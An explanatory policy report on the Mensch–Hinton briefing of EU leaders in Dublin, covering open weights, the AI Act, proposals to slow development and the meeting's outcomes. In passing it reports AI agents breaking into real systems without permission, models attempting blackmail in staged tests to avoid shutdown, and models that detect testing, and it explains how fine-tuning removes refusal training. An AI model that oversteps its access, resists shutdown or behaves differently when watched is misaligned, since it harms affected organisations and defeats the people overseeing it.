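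Mensch and Hinton were due to discuss these issues on 8 June 2026. *AI and Systemic Risks*, an announcement from Ifri, a French institute for international relations, describes a dialogue between them about critical infrastructure, the balance of power and the lack of tools for governing AI. On 10 June, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that Mensch was accusing his American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (marketing by fear), so Hinton does not seem to have persuaded him.

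In September Mensch changed his emphasis. He told CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", as quoted in Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). He said that agents with many tools are very dynamic and can do unexpected things. By accusing competitors of negligence, he implicitly conceded that their technology can do harm.

He had several recent examples to draw on. The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Earlier that month, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission. In July, Anthropic had described three cases in which its models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems.

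Negligence explains some of this, but probably not all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved worst in the UK AI Security Institute's July test, yet Anthropic talks about safety more than almost any other lab. If carelessness were the main cause, another lab's model would probably have behaved worst.

Hinton thinks the present incidents matter mainly as a sign of what is coming. In July 2025 he compared current AI to a cute tiger cub, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). A cub is easy to handle, but its owner needs to be sure it will not want to kill anyone when it grows up. He pointed out that models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. That happened in staged tests, so it is evidence that models will try blackmail, but not that they would succeed in practice.

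### Should companies publish the weights of powerful models?

Mistral publishes weights so that nobody can take a model away from its users, and so that outsiders can examine it. Mensch told TIME, apparently in 2024, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models", and said he saw only benefits. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, describes openness as Mistral's way of beating better-funded competitors. Free models also help the business by attracting developers whom a small company could not otherwise reach, some of whom become paying customers.

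Hinton has long opposed publishing the weights of powerful models. In interviews in 2025 he compared the weights to the fissile material in a nuclear weapon. Few countries can build a bomb because the material is hard to make, and the cost of training similarly keeps most criminals from building a powerful AI model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can avoid that cost and pay only for a little extra training.

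Extra training can remove a model's safeguards. A model refuses to help with, say, a cyberattack because its developer trained it to refuse, and the effects of this training are stored in the same weights as everything else it learned. Someone who has the weights can train the model further on examples of obedient answers until it stops refusing. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 with a single graphics chip and less than $200. A filter that runs separately from the model is even easier to remove, because the user can leave it out.

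A closed model can also be misused, but its developer can watch for this, block accounts that misuse it and fix the weakness for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Mensch's oldest reply is that a model is a tool, and that safety belongs in the products people build with it. Mistral's first model, in 2023, would explain in detail how to make a bomb, which its competitors' models refused to do. "It was not a mistake," he told a conference that autumn, according to Sifted, and he compared the model to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware. The comparison is weaker now, because the best models of 2026 can find a way into a company's network by themselves, which a programming language cannot do.

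Mensch's better reply is that withholding one model achieves little if others are just as capable. In May 2026 he told French deputies that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same security flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. If he is right, Anthropic gains little by restricting access to Mythos, but it also follows that Mistral is publishing a hacking tool of similar quality.

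The argument mostly works for Mistral's current model, Large 4. An attacker who wanted an open-weight model would probably choose one of the Chinese models that are better at hacking, so Mistral added little to the danger by releasing it.

But the argument only works for a company that is behind. Mensch wants Mistral to reach the frontier, and in October he said it was only a few months from catching up with the American labs (*Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, Journal du Net, 2026). If he succeeds and still publishes everything, Mistral will be the first to give the public some dangerous ability, and it will no longer be able to say that others already have.

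The two men also disagree about scrutiny. Thousands of programmers can read open-source software and correct mistakes, but Hinton objects that nobody can look through a trillion weights and see which one is wrong. He is right, though researchers can still learn a lot from weights by running experiments on the model, including some that a closed developer would not allow. Open weights also help defenders. In July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to respond to the break-in.

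Europe could get much of what Mensch wants without publishing the most dangerous models. A hospital or a ministry needs its own copy of the weights, but the weights do not have to be public. Mistral already lets some business customers run unpublished models on their own servers. It could do the same with a model too risky to publish, and Europe would still have a model that no foreign government could switch off. However, outside researchers would lose free access, and each additional copy would increase the risk of theft.

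### How strict should the law be?

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models at two levels. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document it, give information about it to the companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two requirements.

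Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). The developer must test such a model, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

Large 4 is probably in the stricter group. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations at about 34 trillion tokens, which is high but not unusual. An estimate based on computing power supports the same conclusion. A 10-megawatt cluster can hold about 5,000 current Nvidia chips, and if each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would reach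 the threshold in a little over three weeks. Mistral probably trained its largest model for longer than that.

Mensch opposed rules of this kind while the EU was still negotiating the law. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in November 2023, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He wanted the EU to regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself.

On 3 July 2025, Mensch and the heads of more than 40 other European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. A week later the Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Mistral said it would sign, but Meta refused. Signing was voluntary, but it gave Mistral an accepted way to meet duties that were about to begin, so it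 did not necessarily conflict with asking for a delay.

The Commission rejected the pause at the time, but in November 2025 it proposed a partial one as part of the digital omnibus, a package of simpler digital rules. The Parliament and national governments agreed on new dates in May 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
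| Commission's power to fine their developers | August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

By Mensch's own argument from 2023, the EU delayed the wrong rules. It postponed the rules on uses of AI, which he had said were the right ones to have, and kept the rules on models.

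Hinton wants stricter rules than those in the Act. Loupia (2026) reports in *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* that shortly before the Dublin meeting he called for checks on models before their release. Under the Act, a developer assesses its own model and does not need a licence to release it. The Commission can intervene later and order a recall, but a recall achieves little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Checks before release therefore matter most for the models whose weights Mistral publishes.

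Loupia also reports that Hinton expects an AI "Chernobyl", a huge failure of the electricity supply or the banks, by the end of 2027. Unlike this forecast, his estimate of the risk of extinction has no deadline.

They also disagree about military AI. In 2025 Hinton criticised the EU's rules because they do not apply to military uses. Mistral earns 10 to 15% of its revenue from defence, and Mensch has said that choices about how such customers deploy its technology "are not our business", according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 position that governments should regulate uses instead of models, because the military exemption leaves some of the most dangerous uses with no rules under the Act.

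Mensch suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic ask for regulation to stop others from catching up. The suspicion is reasonable, because compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, for example, that would be over 1% of Mistral's annual revenue in early 2026 but only about 0.025% of OpenAI's. The uneven burden is a reason for a public institute to run and pay for the tests, but it does not make a dangerous model any safer. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, does not have the motive that Mensch attributes to the labs.

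### Should development slow down?

Mensch opposes a pause. Constantin reports that Mistral has no plans to slow the development of its advanced models, and that Mensch called the American lead "not extremely large". In May he told French deputies that Europe had two years left, so a long pause would use up most of the time he thinks it has. Mistral also has a revenue target to meet, which French Tech Journal reports was €1 billion by the end of 2026.

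Hinton's position on slowing AI development has changed. In June 2025 he did not think a slowdown was possible, because countries and companies were competing too hard. That October he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. By November 2026 he wanted to slow everyone down, although he has not explained in much detail how governments would enforce this.

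The labs had begun to talk about slowing down. *La dernière invention ?*, by the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, summarises the position of the two leading companies as continuing their work while saying they may have to interrupt it. Many researchers want governments to turn these vague intentions into legal duties. Mensch sees the labs' statements as a tactic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic".

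The accusation fits regulation better than a slowdown. Expensive rules can protect the leading companies, but if those companies slow down and Mistral does not, Mistral catches up. A slowdown would hurt Mistral mainly if it applied to everyone equally and so kept Mistral as far behind as it is now.

### Can a government follow both?

Both men could probably accept rules on containing agents. Mensch says companies need systems to contain them, and Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring tools. Hinton signed the October letter asking for international containment standards. Rules on how to isolate a hacking test would not stop Mistral from training or selling anything. Mensch might still object if American labs wrote the rules. Pajot (2026), in *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, also sees a danger of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

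Combining European computing power with a limit on training is harder, but the two are compatible. The 27 governments could fund the seven gigafactories and also back a treaty that forbids anyone to train an AI that can do AI research without people, until an international body agrees that it is safe. Most of the computing would go to running existing models and training ordinary ones, which the treaty would allow. Countries with nuclear power stations likewise support limits on nuclear weapons and let inspectors in.

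The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. A finished large gigafactory, with 100,000 chips, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. Inspectors would have to watch Europe's data centres as well as America's and China's, and the limit would be a little harder to enforce everywhere. Governments can reduce this problem if they act before the sites open. They could require operators that receive public money to admit inspectors and report every large training run, including those of private customers.

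They would also have to decide what to measure. A limit on computing operations is fairly easy to check, but it goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. A limit on what a model can do addresses the danger more directly, but it depends on tests, and some models now detect when they are being tested.

Under such a treaty Mensch would have to give up the idea that Europe should keep up with the most advanced AI however capable it becomes. Mistral could advance only as far as the limit. It would also have to submit its most capable models for testing before publishing them, and keep the weights of some private. In return he would get the computing and the public orders, and Mistral would have a chance to catch up because its American competitors would reach the limit first.

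Hinton would have to accept another serious competitor in a race he would like to slow, and much more computing in the world. He would also have to accept open-weight models below the limit, even though criminals can misuse them. In return, governments could devote about a third of the computing time they buy at the seven finished sites to safety, the share he suggested for AI companies in 2025. Safety researchers could then use up to about 68,000 chips, more than ten times as many as Mistral's cluster probably has.

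The combination also makes sense for a government unsure which of them to believe. If Hinton is right about the next couple of years, the gigafactories will open too late to make much difference, and the limit will matter a great deal. If he is wrong, Europe will have useful computing capacity and a treaty that restricts almost nobody for some time.

All this assumes that the United States and China join. AI had reached the UN Security Council by October, when France's foreign minister looked back on events there. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) calls them an unprecedented sequence. But the United States and China both have a veto in the Council, and nobody can force them to sign a treaty. If they refused, a limit would bind only Europe, which is already behind, and governments would have to choose between Mensch's advice and Hinton's. Mensch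 would tell them to keep building. Hinton was not convinced when Anthropic gave competition with China as its reason to carry on, and he would probably not accept that reason from Europe either.

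## Why were these two invited?

There is no known public explanation for why António Costa, the president of the European Council, invited Mensch and Hinton. He probably wanted one speaker for each half of his agenda and picked two well-known people no government would object to.

The published extracts from Costa's letter give his reasons for discussing AI but not for the choice of guests. *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) quotes the letter, describes the agenda and names the speakers, but also gives no reason for inviting them. Stanciuc calls Mensch the "standard-bearer" for European AI sovereignty and Hinton "the field's most prominent worrier". Those are a journalist's labels, though Costa's staff may well have seen the two men the same way.

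### Who chose them?

Costa almost certainly invited Mensch and Hinton. He announced that Mensch would attend, and both presentations were on the agenda he sent to the leaders. He had also invited the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to the leaders' summit in March, according to Lisboeta News' *Costa invites Guterres to EU leaders' summit focused on Iran and competitiveness* (2026). The Irish government organised the Dublin meeting and may have had a say in the choice of guests, but there is no evidence that it proposed either man.

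The other governments could probably have blocked an invitation without a formal veto. Under the European Council's rules of procedure, the president can propose a meeting with outsiders alongside a formal summit, but every member has to agree. The rules for informal meetings are looser, but Costa is still unlikely to have invited a guest whom one of the 27 leaders did not want to hear. This favours famous and fairly safe guests.

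France had the clearest interest in the choice. President Emmanuel Macron has promoted Mistral for years, and in February 2025 he urged people to use its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. He may have suggested Mensch, but there is no evidence that he did, and Costa had his own good reasons to think of Mistral. No report names another candidate for either place.

### The likely reasons

The agenda best explains the choice. According to Carolan, the two guests would speak first, and the leaders would then hold a two-part discussion, with one part on competitiveness and sovereignty and the other on safety and governance. Mensch had spent the autumn arguing about the first subject and Hinton about the second.

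Carolan thinks the two parts reflect a tension in EU policy. The EU spent a decade writing rules for technology companies and now worries that it has too few of its own. Inviting one guest from each side would have given the leaders something to argue about. But the agenda and the guests became public together, so Costa may equally have thought of the guests first and arranged the discussion around them.

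Mensch and Hinton's expertise also fit security less well than the other subjects. In the weeks before the meeting, hackers had attacked supermarket refrigeration systems across Europe and raised the temperature in some coolers to as much as 50°C. Carolan reports that the attack affected 13 SuperValu shops in Ireland. Hinton can explain why AI agents might attack computer networks, but the head of a national cybersecurity agency would know more about how to protect a supermarket's systems.

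Mistral was the natural choice if Costa wanted a European company that builds frontier models, because it had no close European rival. It was a less obvious choice if he wanted a company that could talk about competitiveness in general. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, is worth many times as much as Mistral. Inviting its chief executive instead of Mensch would have started the leaders' discussion with a field in which Europe leads the world, rather than one in which it is behind. ASML would not have been a neutral choice either, since it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025.

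Costa could also have invited a company that uses AI. Von der Leyen had emphasised adoption in September, and the head of Legora, the Swedish legal software company, would have defended that position against Mensch's. Or Costa could have invited several companies. *EU čelnici raspravljali o AI-ju* (Šaravanja, 2026) reports that Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought technology innovators and European leaders together at the Élysée Palace on 2 December. The article's keywords include Mistral and ASML, though that does not prove that both attended.

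Hinton was a Nobel laureate with no employer. His warnings about AI companies are easier to believe because he left one in order to give them. He has invested in the industry at least once, in 2021, when he put money into Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. But if he still owns the shares, a slowdown would probably cost him money, so the investment is hardly a motive for his warnings.

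Hinton's greater fame may be part of the reason Costa chose him over Yoshua Bengio, since scientific standing alone does not explain the choice. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by some 30 countries and the EU, and helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so he knew much more about the governance questions on the agenda. The day after the meeting, the headline of Burne's Irish Examiner article was about Hinton's warning, not money for data centres.

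Costa may also have wanted to avoid inviting an American laboratory. The June cut-off of Anthropic's models had unsettled European governments, and the leaders' steering note listed their dependence on foreign suppliers. An American chief executive would have been an awkward guest at a discussion about relying less on American companies. Hinton, who was born in Britain and works in Toronto, also came from outside the EU, but the EU had friendlier relations with Canada than with the United States. Costa had been in Montreal for a summit with Canada on 29 October, five days before he announced the Dublin programme. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was in Dublin for the larger summit the day before the AI discussion.

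This explanation has the least evidence, because nothing shows that Costa considered an American guest and decided against it. European governments do not avoid American AI companies on principle. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both attended the AI summit that Macron hosted in Paris in February 2025. An American lab would also have been useful in the safety discussion, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused the July incidents and the leaders could have asked what the companies had changed since. Mensch and Hinton themselves have ties to American industry, since both worked for Google until 2023 and Mistral has American shareholders.

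### What outside speakers are usually for

EU leaders often hear from outsiders, but rarely from the head of a company. In recent years, most of their guests have either presented a report or represented a government or international organisation.

| Meeting | Guests | Why they were there |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024, Brussels | Enrico Letta, former Italian prime minister | To present a report on the single market |
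| November 2024, Budapest | Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank | To present a report on competitiveness |
| February 2025, Brussels | Mark Rutte of NATO and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer | To discuss defence |
| February 2026, Alden Biesen, Belgium | Draghi and Letta | To discuss competitiveness again |
| March 2026, Brussels | António Guterres of the UN (invited) | A summit on the war in Iran and competitiveness |
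| April 2026, Cyprus | Regional partners | To discuss the Middle East |
| November 2026, Dublin | Mensch and Hinton | To discuss AI |

In *Informal EU leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026*, his invitation to the Alden Biesen meeting, Costa (2026) wrote that the defence meeting a year earlier had given "a strong boost" to European defence, and that he wanted "the same political impulse" for competitiveness. He was judging his own meeting, but the invitation shows what he wants from informal meetings on a single subject. A guest at such a meeting helps the leaders agree that a problem is urgent, and officials work out the details later.

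Costa has not always had guests join the leaders for the main discussion. Before the Cyprus meeting, he told the leaders in *Informal meeting of heads of state or government of 23-24 April 2026* that they would meet the regional partners after their own meeting of the 27. Mensch and Hinton were more closely involved in the leaders' deliberations, since several accounts describe the leaders as holding the discussion with the two men.

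Draghi and Letta are the best comparison, because they also came as experts on an economic question. But they came with a mandate, since the Commission had asked Draghi for his report and Letta had also written his at the EU's request. Letta visited 65 European cities and held more than 400 meetings while writing it, so trade unions, small companies and critics could all put their case to him, and anyone could check the result once he published it. Draghi's report contains 383 recommendations, and researchers have since counted how many the EU has carried out.

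Mensch and Hinton were more like witnesses at a parliamentary hearing, who give their own opinion and leave, though a hearing normally has more than two witnesses and is often public. Nobody had asked either of them for a report. Mistral's playbook contains measures that could be counted in the same way as Draghi's, but they are what one company wants, and there is no sign that the leaders agreed to work through them.

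Much of the evidence in a commissioned report would have been out of date by the time it was finished, because AI changes quickly and Draghi's report took about a year. A report delivered in May 2026 would have missed the June cut-off and the July break-in, two of the events that mattered most to the discussion in Dublin. Mensch and Hinton had followed the news all autumn, so they could at least discuss recent events.

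### A company chief as adviser

An obvious objection to Mensch's presence in Dublin is that he was advising governments on spending and procurement from which his company could earn a great deal of money. No competitor, customer or taxpayers' representative was there as a guest to answer him. Nobody seems to have objected publicly.

The usual reply to concerns about Mensch's commercial interest is that the leaders knew who he was. Prime ministers often hear from companies and can allow for an interest this open. It would also be hard to find someone who has built large models in Europe and has no stake in building more. A retired expert would be more neutral, but would know less about what the work costs after a year or two away from it.

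This reply is fair but incomplete, because the meeting was private. When Mensch exaggerated the size of public procurement to French deputies in May, reporters covered the hearing, so outsiders could notice the mistake. If he repeated the number in Dublin, a leader would have had to recognise the error during the meeting. Costa could easily have dealt with most of the problem by publishing the two presentations, or by inviting a second business guest who buys AI instead of selling it.

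### Who was missing

The other objections concern people who were not invited. Most of the published criticism is about a different event, Ireland's International AI Summit in October. Carolan writes that industry speakers dominated that summit and that no civil society organisation was on its agenda.

Ireland's human rights commission wrote to the enterprise ministry on 17 April to welcome the October summit and ask for fundamental rights to be part of the programme (IHREC's *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026)). Two months later it wrote again, saying it had received no answer (IHREC's *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026)). Costa was not responsible for the summit or the ministry's failure to reply. But his own guest list, a month after the summit, also included no one to represent fundamental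 rights, so the criticism applies to it almost as well.

The gap mattered because the leaders discussed rights, democracy and labour markets, and neither guest specialises in any of these. On jobs, for example, they heard from Hinton, a computer scientist whose best-known forecast about a profession had failed. A labour economist such as Anders Humlum, who measured the effect of chatbots on Danish workers, could have presented the data so far, and a trade unionist could have described how employers are using the technology.

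No guest represented smaller companies either. Mensch has argued that his proposals would help them, and the computing vouchers in Mistral's playbook probably would. But a firm with 20 employees mostly wants AI that is cheap and works well, wherever it comes from, and a preference for European suppliers might raise the price.

Costa has a partial answer on workers. According to EconoTimes, he said that AI and its effects on society would be central to the EU's Social Summit in 2027. Trade unions and employers also meet him and von der Leyen regularly at the Tripartite Social Summit, normally shortly before a European Council. Both summits give workers a chance to be heard, but the Tripartite Social Summit does not include all 27 leaders, and the 2027 summit comes after many of the arguments about AI spending in the next EU budget.

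Lack of time is a better excuse for inviting only two guests. Suppose the leaders had two hours for AI. The 27 leaders, Costa and von der Leyen could each speak for about four minutes if no guest spoke. Two guests speaking for 15 minutes each would use a quarter of the session, and eight would use all of it. Ukraine was also on the agenda. An informal meeting is supposed to let leaders talk to one another, and inviting many experts would have defeated that purpose.

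That excuse does not apply to the choice of scientist. Many AI researchers think extinction is less likely than Hinton does. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, and the median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. More than a third of them gave at least 10%, so Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is not a fringe view. But a leader who heard only him could easily have mistaken his estimate for the consensus.

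The programme included a sceptic, Mensch, who had called extreme risks science fiction in February. He trained as a researcher, so he can argue the point on its merits. But he also sells the technology, and pairing him with Hinton made a disagreement among scientists look like one between science and business. Inviting Yann LeCun, the most famous sceptical scientist, would not have solved this problem. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he has since founded an AI company in Paris. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton would have been a better choice. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades and that people can keep it under control, as they have with earlier technologies.

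Other organisers have included Hinton in a broader group of experts. In September 2025 he joined a group at the Vatican that also included Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Abeba Birhane, who directs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025). Birhane is known for her work on harm that AI already does. In 2020 she and Vinay Prabhu found racist and sexist labels in a widely used collection of training images, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew the collection. She could have spoken to the leaders about fundamental rights from her own research, and her university is a short walk from where they met.

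## What did the leaders do after hearing them?

The leaders decided very little about AI in Dublin. They called for more investment and agreed to discuss AI again in February 2027. No one mentioned Mensch or Hinton in the closing remarks that the press reported. Most of what the EU did about AI in the next three weeks had begun before the briefing.

### The closing remarks

An informal meeting adopts no conclusions, so the European Council's summary is the closest thing to an official outcome. According to EconoTimes, the leaders discussed where Europe stands in AI and how the technology affects society, with trust, safety and security among the issues. They also discussed funding AI, building more of it in Europe, relying less on outsiders and securing affordable clean energy. The summary lists topics but records no decisions, and its economic topics closely follow the steering note that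 the leaders had received beforehand.

Costa was a little more specific. He wanted Europe to adopt AI faster, reduce its critical dependencies and raise more public and private money, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Von der Leyen had stressed faster adoption in September, and dependence is Mensch's main concern, so Costa backed both priorities. He also said the EU's next long-term budget would be decisive, above all the proposed European Competitiveness Fund. He was presumably addressing the governments that want a smaller budget.

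On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation on AI governance. He had already put governance on the agenda in a post on 3 November, ten days before Hinton spoke, but he did not mention supervision in that post, which The Brussels Times quoted. Hinton may have influenced the addition, though the programme had always included a session on safety. The reported remarks include nothing about a shut-down law or an international body for containment standards, the more concrete ideas Hinton had supported that autumn.

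Von der Leyen estimated at the meeting that Europe needs at least €500 billion of investment. Reports differ on what the money would pay for. Xinhua describes it as the cost of Europe's wider ambitions for technological sovereignty. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA, mentions computing power and Europe's own frontier models. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) presents it as money for start-ups' computing power. By the end of the month she was also including energy and the mining of minerals for chips. The figure probably covers the whole supply chain, with each reporter picking out a part of it.

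The sum is two and a half times the InvestAI programme and almost 17 times the gigafactory plan. Von der Leyen said most of it would come from private investors. If governments paid a third, as they would for the gigafactories, their share would be about €167 billion. That is roughly 40% of the Commission's proposed Competitiveness Fund, which also has to pay for areas such as clean technology, health and defence.

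Mensch's briefing can hardly have caused von der Leyen's shift from emphasising the use of AI in September to talking about European frontier models. Trend.at attributes the €500 billion to new estimates by the Commission, and officials do not produce an estimate like that between a morning briefing and an afternoon press conference. She had also called a European AI essential for independence back in 2025, and Mensch's autumn campaign may have encouraged her to return to that position.

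Of the leaders' statements, Emmanuel Macron's most closely matched a guest's advice. In a post on X, he called for more investment and faster decisions, and said European AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. Those are three of the main shortages that Mistral's playbook describes. But Macron has promoted Mistral for years, so he probably held these views before the Dublin briefing.

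A photograph in The Irish Times' *EU leaders talk it out in Dublin* (2026) shows Micheál Martin, the host, speaking at the closing alongside Costa and von der Leyen. Xinhua quotes Costa and von der Leyen on AI but not Martin, so his government's earlier statements are a better guide to his position.

### Where governments differed

Ireland has more to lose than most countries from a policy of buying European. Ten companies, most of them American, pay more than half of its corporation tax. NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) reports that the government supports European resilience as long as international partners are not shut out. Niamh Smyth, Ireland's AI minister, said in 2025 that Europe could shape its digital future while staying open to "the trusted partners who have been part of our success". Mistral wants a rule that steers public contracts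 away from companies under American control, which would be hard to reconcile with Ireland's position.

French President Emmanuel Macron, by contrast, wants European companies to have European customers, and in February 2026 he called for joint EU borrowing to fund investment in areas such as AI. Germany opposes joint borrowing. It also rejected the Commission's proposal for the 2028–2034 budget within hours of its publication in July 2025, saying that governments were having to save money at home. The Dutch government also called the proposal too high, while Spain had asked for a budget about twice the size of the current one.

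These positions do not closely match views on AI. Germany is backing a bid for one of the large gigafactories while resisting the budget that would pay for part of it. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, agreed to host a meeting of technology companies with Macron, which suggests that a government can want stronger European companies without wanting to send more money to Brussels. Ireland also has to consider its farmers, whose EU subsidies come out of the same budget as the Competitiveness Fund. NewsIreland.EU reported in a headline that Martin was fighting cuts to those subsidies and rejecting a digital tax as farmers marched in Brussels.

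Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, made affordable energy his priority when he arrived in Dublin, according to Newpost.gr's *Στο Δουβλίνο ο Μητσοτάκης* (2026). He also said Europe should limit its dependencies, which hardly anyone in the room would have disputed. Cheap energy would help Greece, which is bidding for a gigafactory.

Governments had already settled the most urgent dispute about AI rules. Sweden's prime minister at the time, Ulf Kristersson, had asked for a pause in the AI Act in June 2025, and that November France and Germany together proposed delaying its rules on high-risk uses by a year. In May 2026, governments and the Parliament agreed on a longer delay. Burne reports that the leaders debated regulation again in Dublin, but the published accounts do not name any government that wanted to make the law stricter or weaken it further.

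The accounts do not report a disagreement over international governance either, perhaps only because nobody had proposed anything definite enough to oppose. A government can support "cooperation" without knowing whether it would accept inspectors in its data centres. Any split would probably appear when someone drafts a text.

### How much time did Ukraine take?

In his invitation of 3 November, Costa announced a meeting about AI alone. By the day of the meeting, the European Council's official event page, *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026), listed two subjects, AI and support for Ukraine.

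Stanciuc writes that Ukraine joined the programme after two American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, flew to Dublin to see President Zelensky on 12 November, just after talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow. But the change began earlier. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had asked for a discussion of who should represent Europe in the peace talks, and Costa replied to her on 5 November, two days after his invitation. The envoys' visit made the question more pressing, particularly because Witkoff said the Europeans would get a place in the next round.

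The governments disagreed about who should fill that place. Meloni wanted one EU representative with a defined mandate. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, argued that the treaties already gave the job to her and Costa, and Estonia's prime minister agreed. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, preferred to leave it to Germany, France and the United Kingdom, which he called the established format. Macron thought Europe should first agree on what it wanted to propose.

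Costa announced a compromise, a team made up of the EU institutions, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. Meloni did not get her single envoy, but Italy got a seat that Merz's format would have denied it. Smaller countries such as Estonia got a promise that the team would work with all member states. Von der Leyen said the team included the European Council and the Commission, which leaves it unclear whether Kallas would take part in person. The next morning, The Irish Times still listed Europe's representation and Ukraine's finances among the outstanding issues.

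No published account gives the time the leaders spent on AI. Newpost.gr reported that the talks began at 9:45, with lunch planned for about one o'clock and the press conference for 4:15. The leaders probably spent at most the morning on AI, about three and a quarter hours, because they must also have discussed the Ukraine team before Costa announced it that afternoon. They were also expected to talk, at least informally, about the next EU budget and the choice of a new head of the European Central Bank.

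It is therefore hard to say whether Ukraine "hijacked" the meeting, as Euronews put it in a headline that morning, before the talks had started. APA wrote afterwards that Costa had "originally" declared AI the main subject, which suggests that it got less attention than planned. The guests may still have had their full time, since they were due to speak first. If any time was lost, it more likely came from the leaders' own discussion after the presentations, when they might have agreed on something.

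Ukraine also competes with AI for money. It faces a €70 billion shortfall in 2027, according to Newpost.gr. That is 14 times what the EU itself plans to put into the gigafactories over several years, and governments have to find it much sooner.

### What happened by early December

| Date | Event | Planned before Dublin? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Apply AI Summit in Brussels | Yes, at least since April |
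| 26–27 November | European Council | Yes |
| 30 November | Industrial AI blueprint for the Commission | Almost certainly |
| 2 December | Macron and Jetten's "Tech Creators" meeting in Paris | Probably, since Macron announced it in Dublin |
| 3 December | Deadline for gigafactory bids | Yes, since October |
| February 2027 | EU leaders return to AI | No sign of it before Dublin |

The Apply AI Summit is the easiest to judge. It followed the leaders' meeting by four days because two sets of officials had chosen nearby dates. The Department of Enterprise's *Harnessing AI* (2026), an Irish government announcement of 13 April, already said that European AI Innovation Month would end in Brussels on 17 November. *European AI Innovation Month*, from DZS, the Czech agency for international education, names the summit as the closing event.

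The European Council of 26 and 27 November mattered more, because the leaders could adopt formal conclusions there. Ukraine's financing for 2027 and beyond was already on its agenda. Von der Leyen had promised in Dublin to bring an ambitious proposal for financing technological sovereignty to the next meeting, so this was the leaders' first chance to turn their call for investment into a decision. It is unclear whether they did. When NewsIreland.EU wrote about the €500 billion three days later, it described an estimate and a split between private and public money, but no decision by the leaders to provide their part.

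The most substantial document of these weeks came from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI and a Danish businessman who once jointly ran the German software company SAP. On 30 November he gave von der Leyen a blueprint for AI in European industry. It contains ten measures to be carried out by 2030 and six priority sectors, according to HuffPost Greece's *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (2026). Snabe delivered it only 17 days after the Dublin briefing, so he must have done most of the work before Mensch and Hinton spoke.

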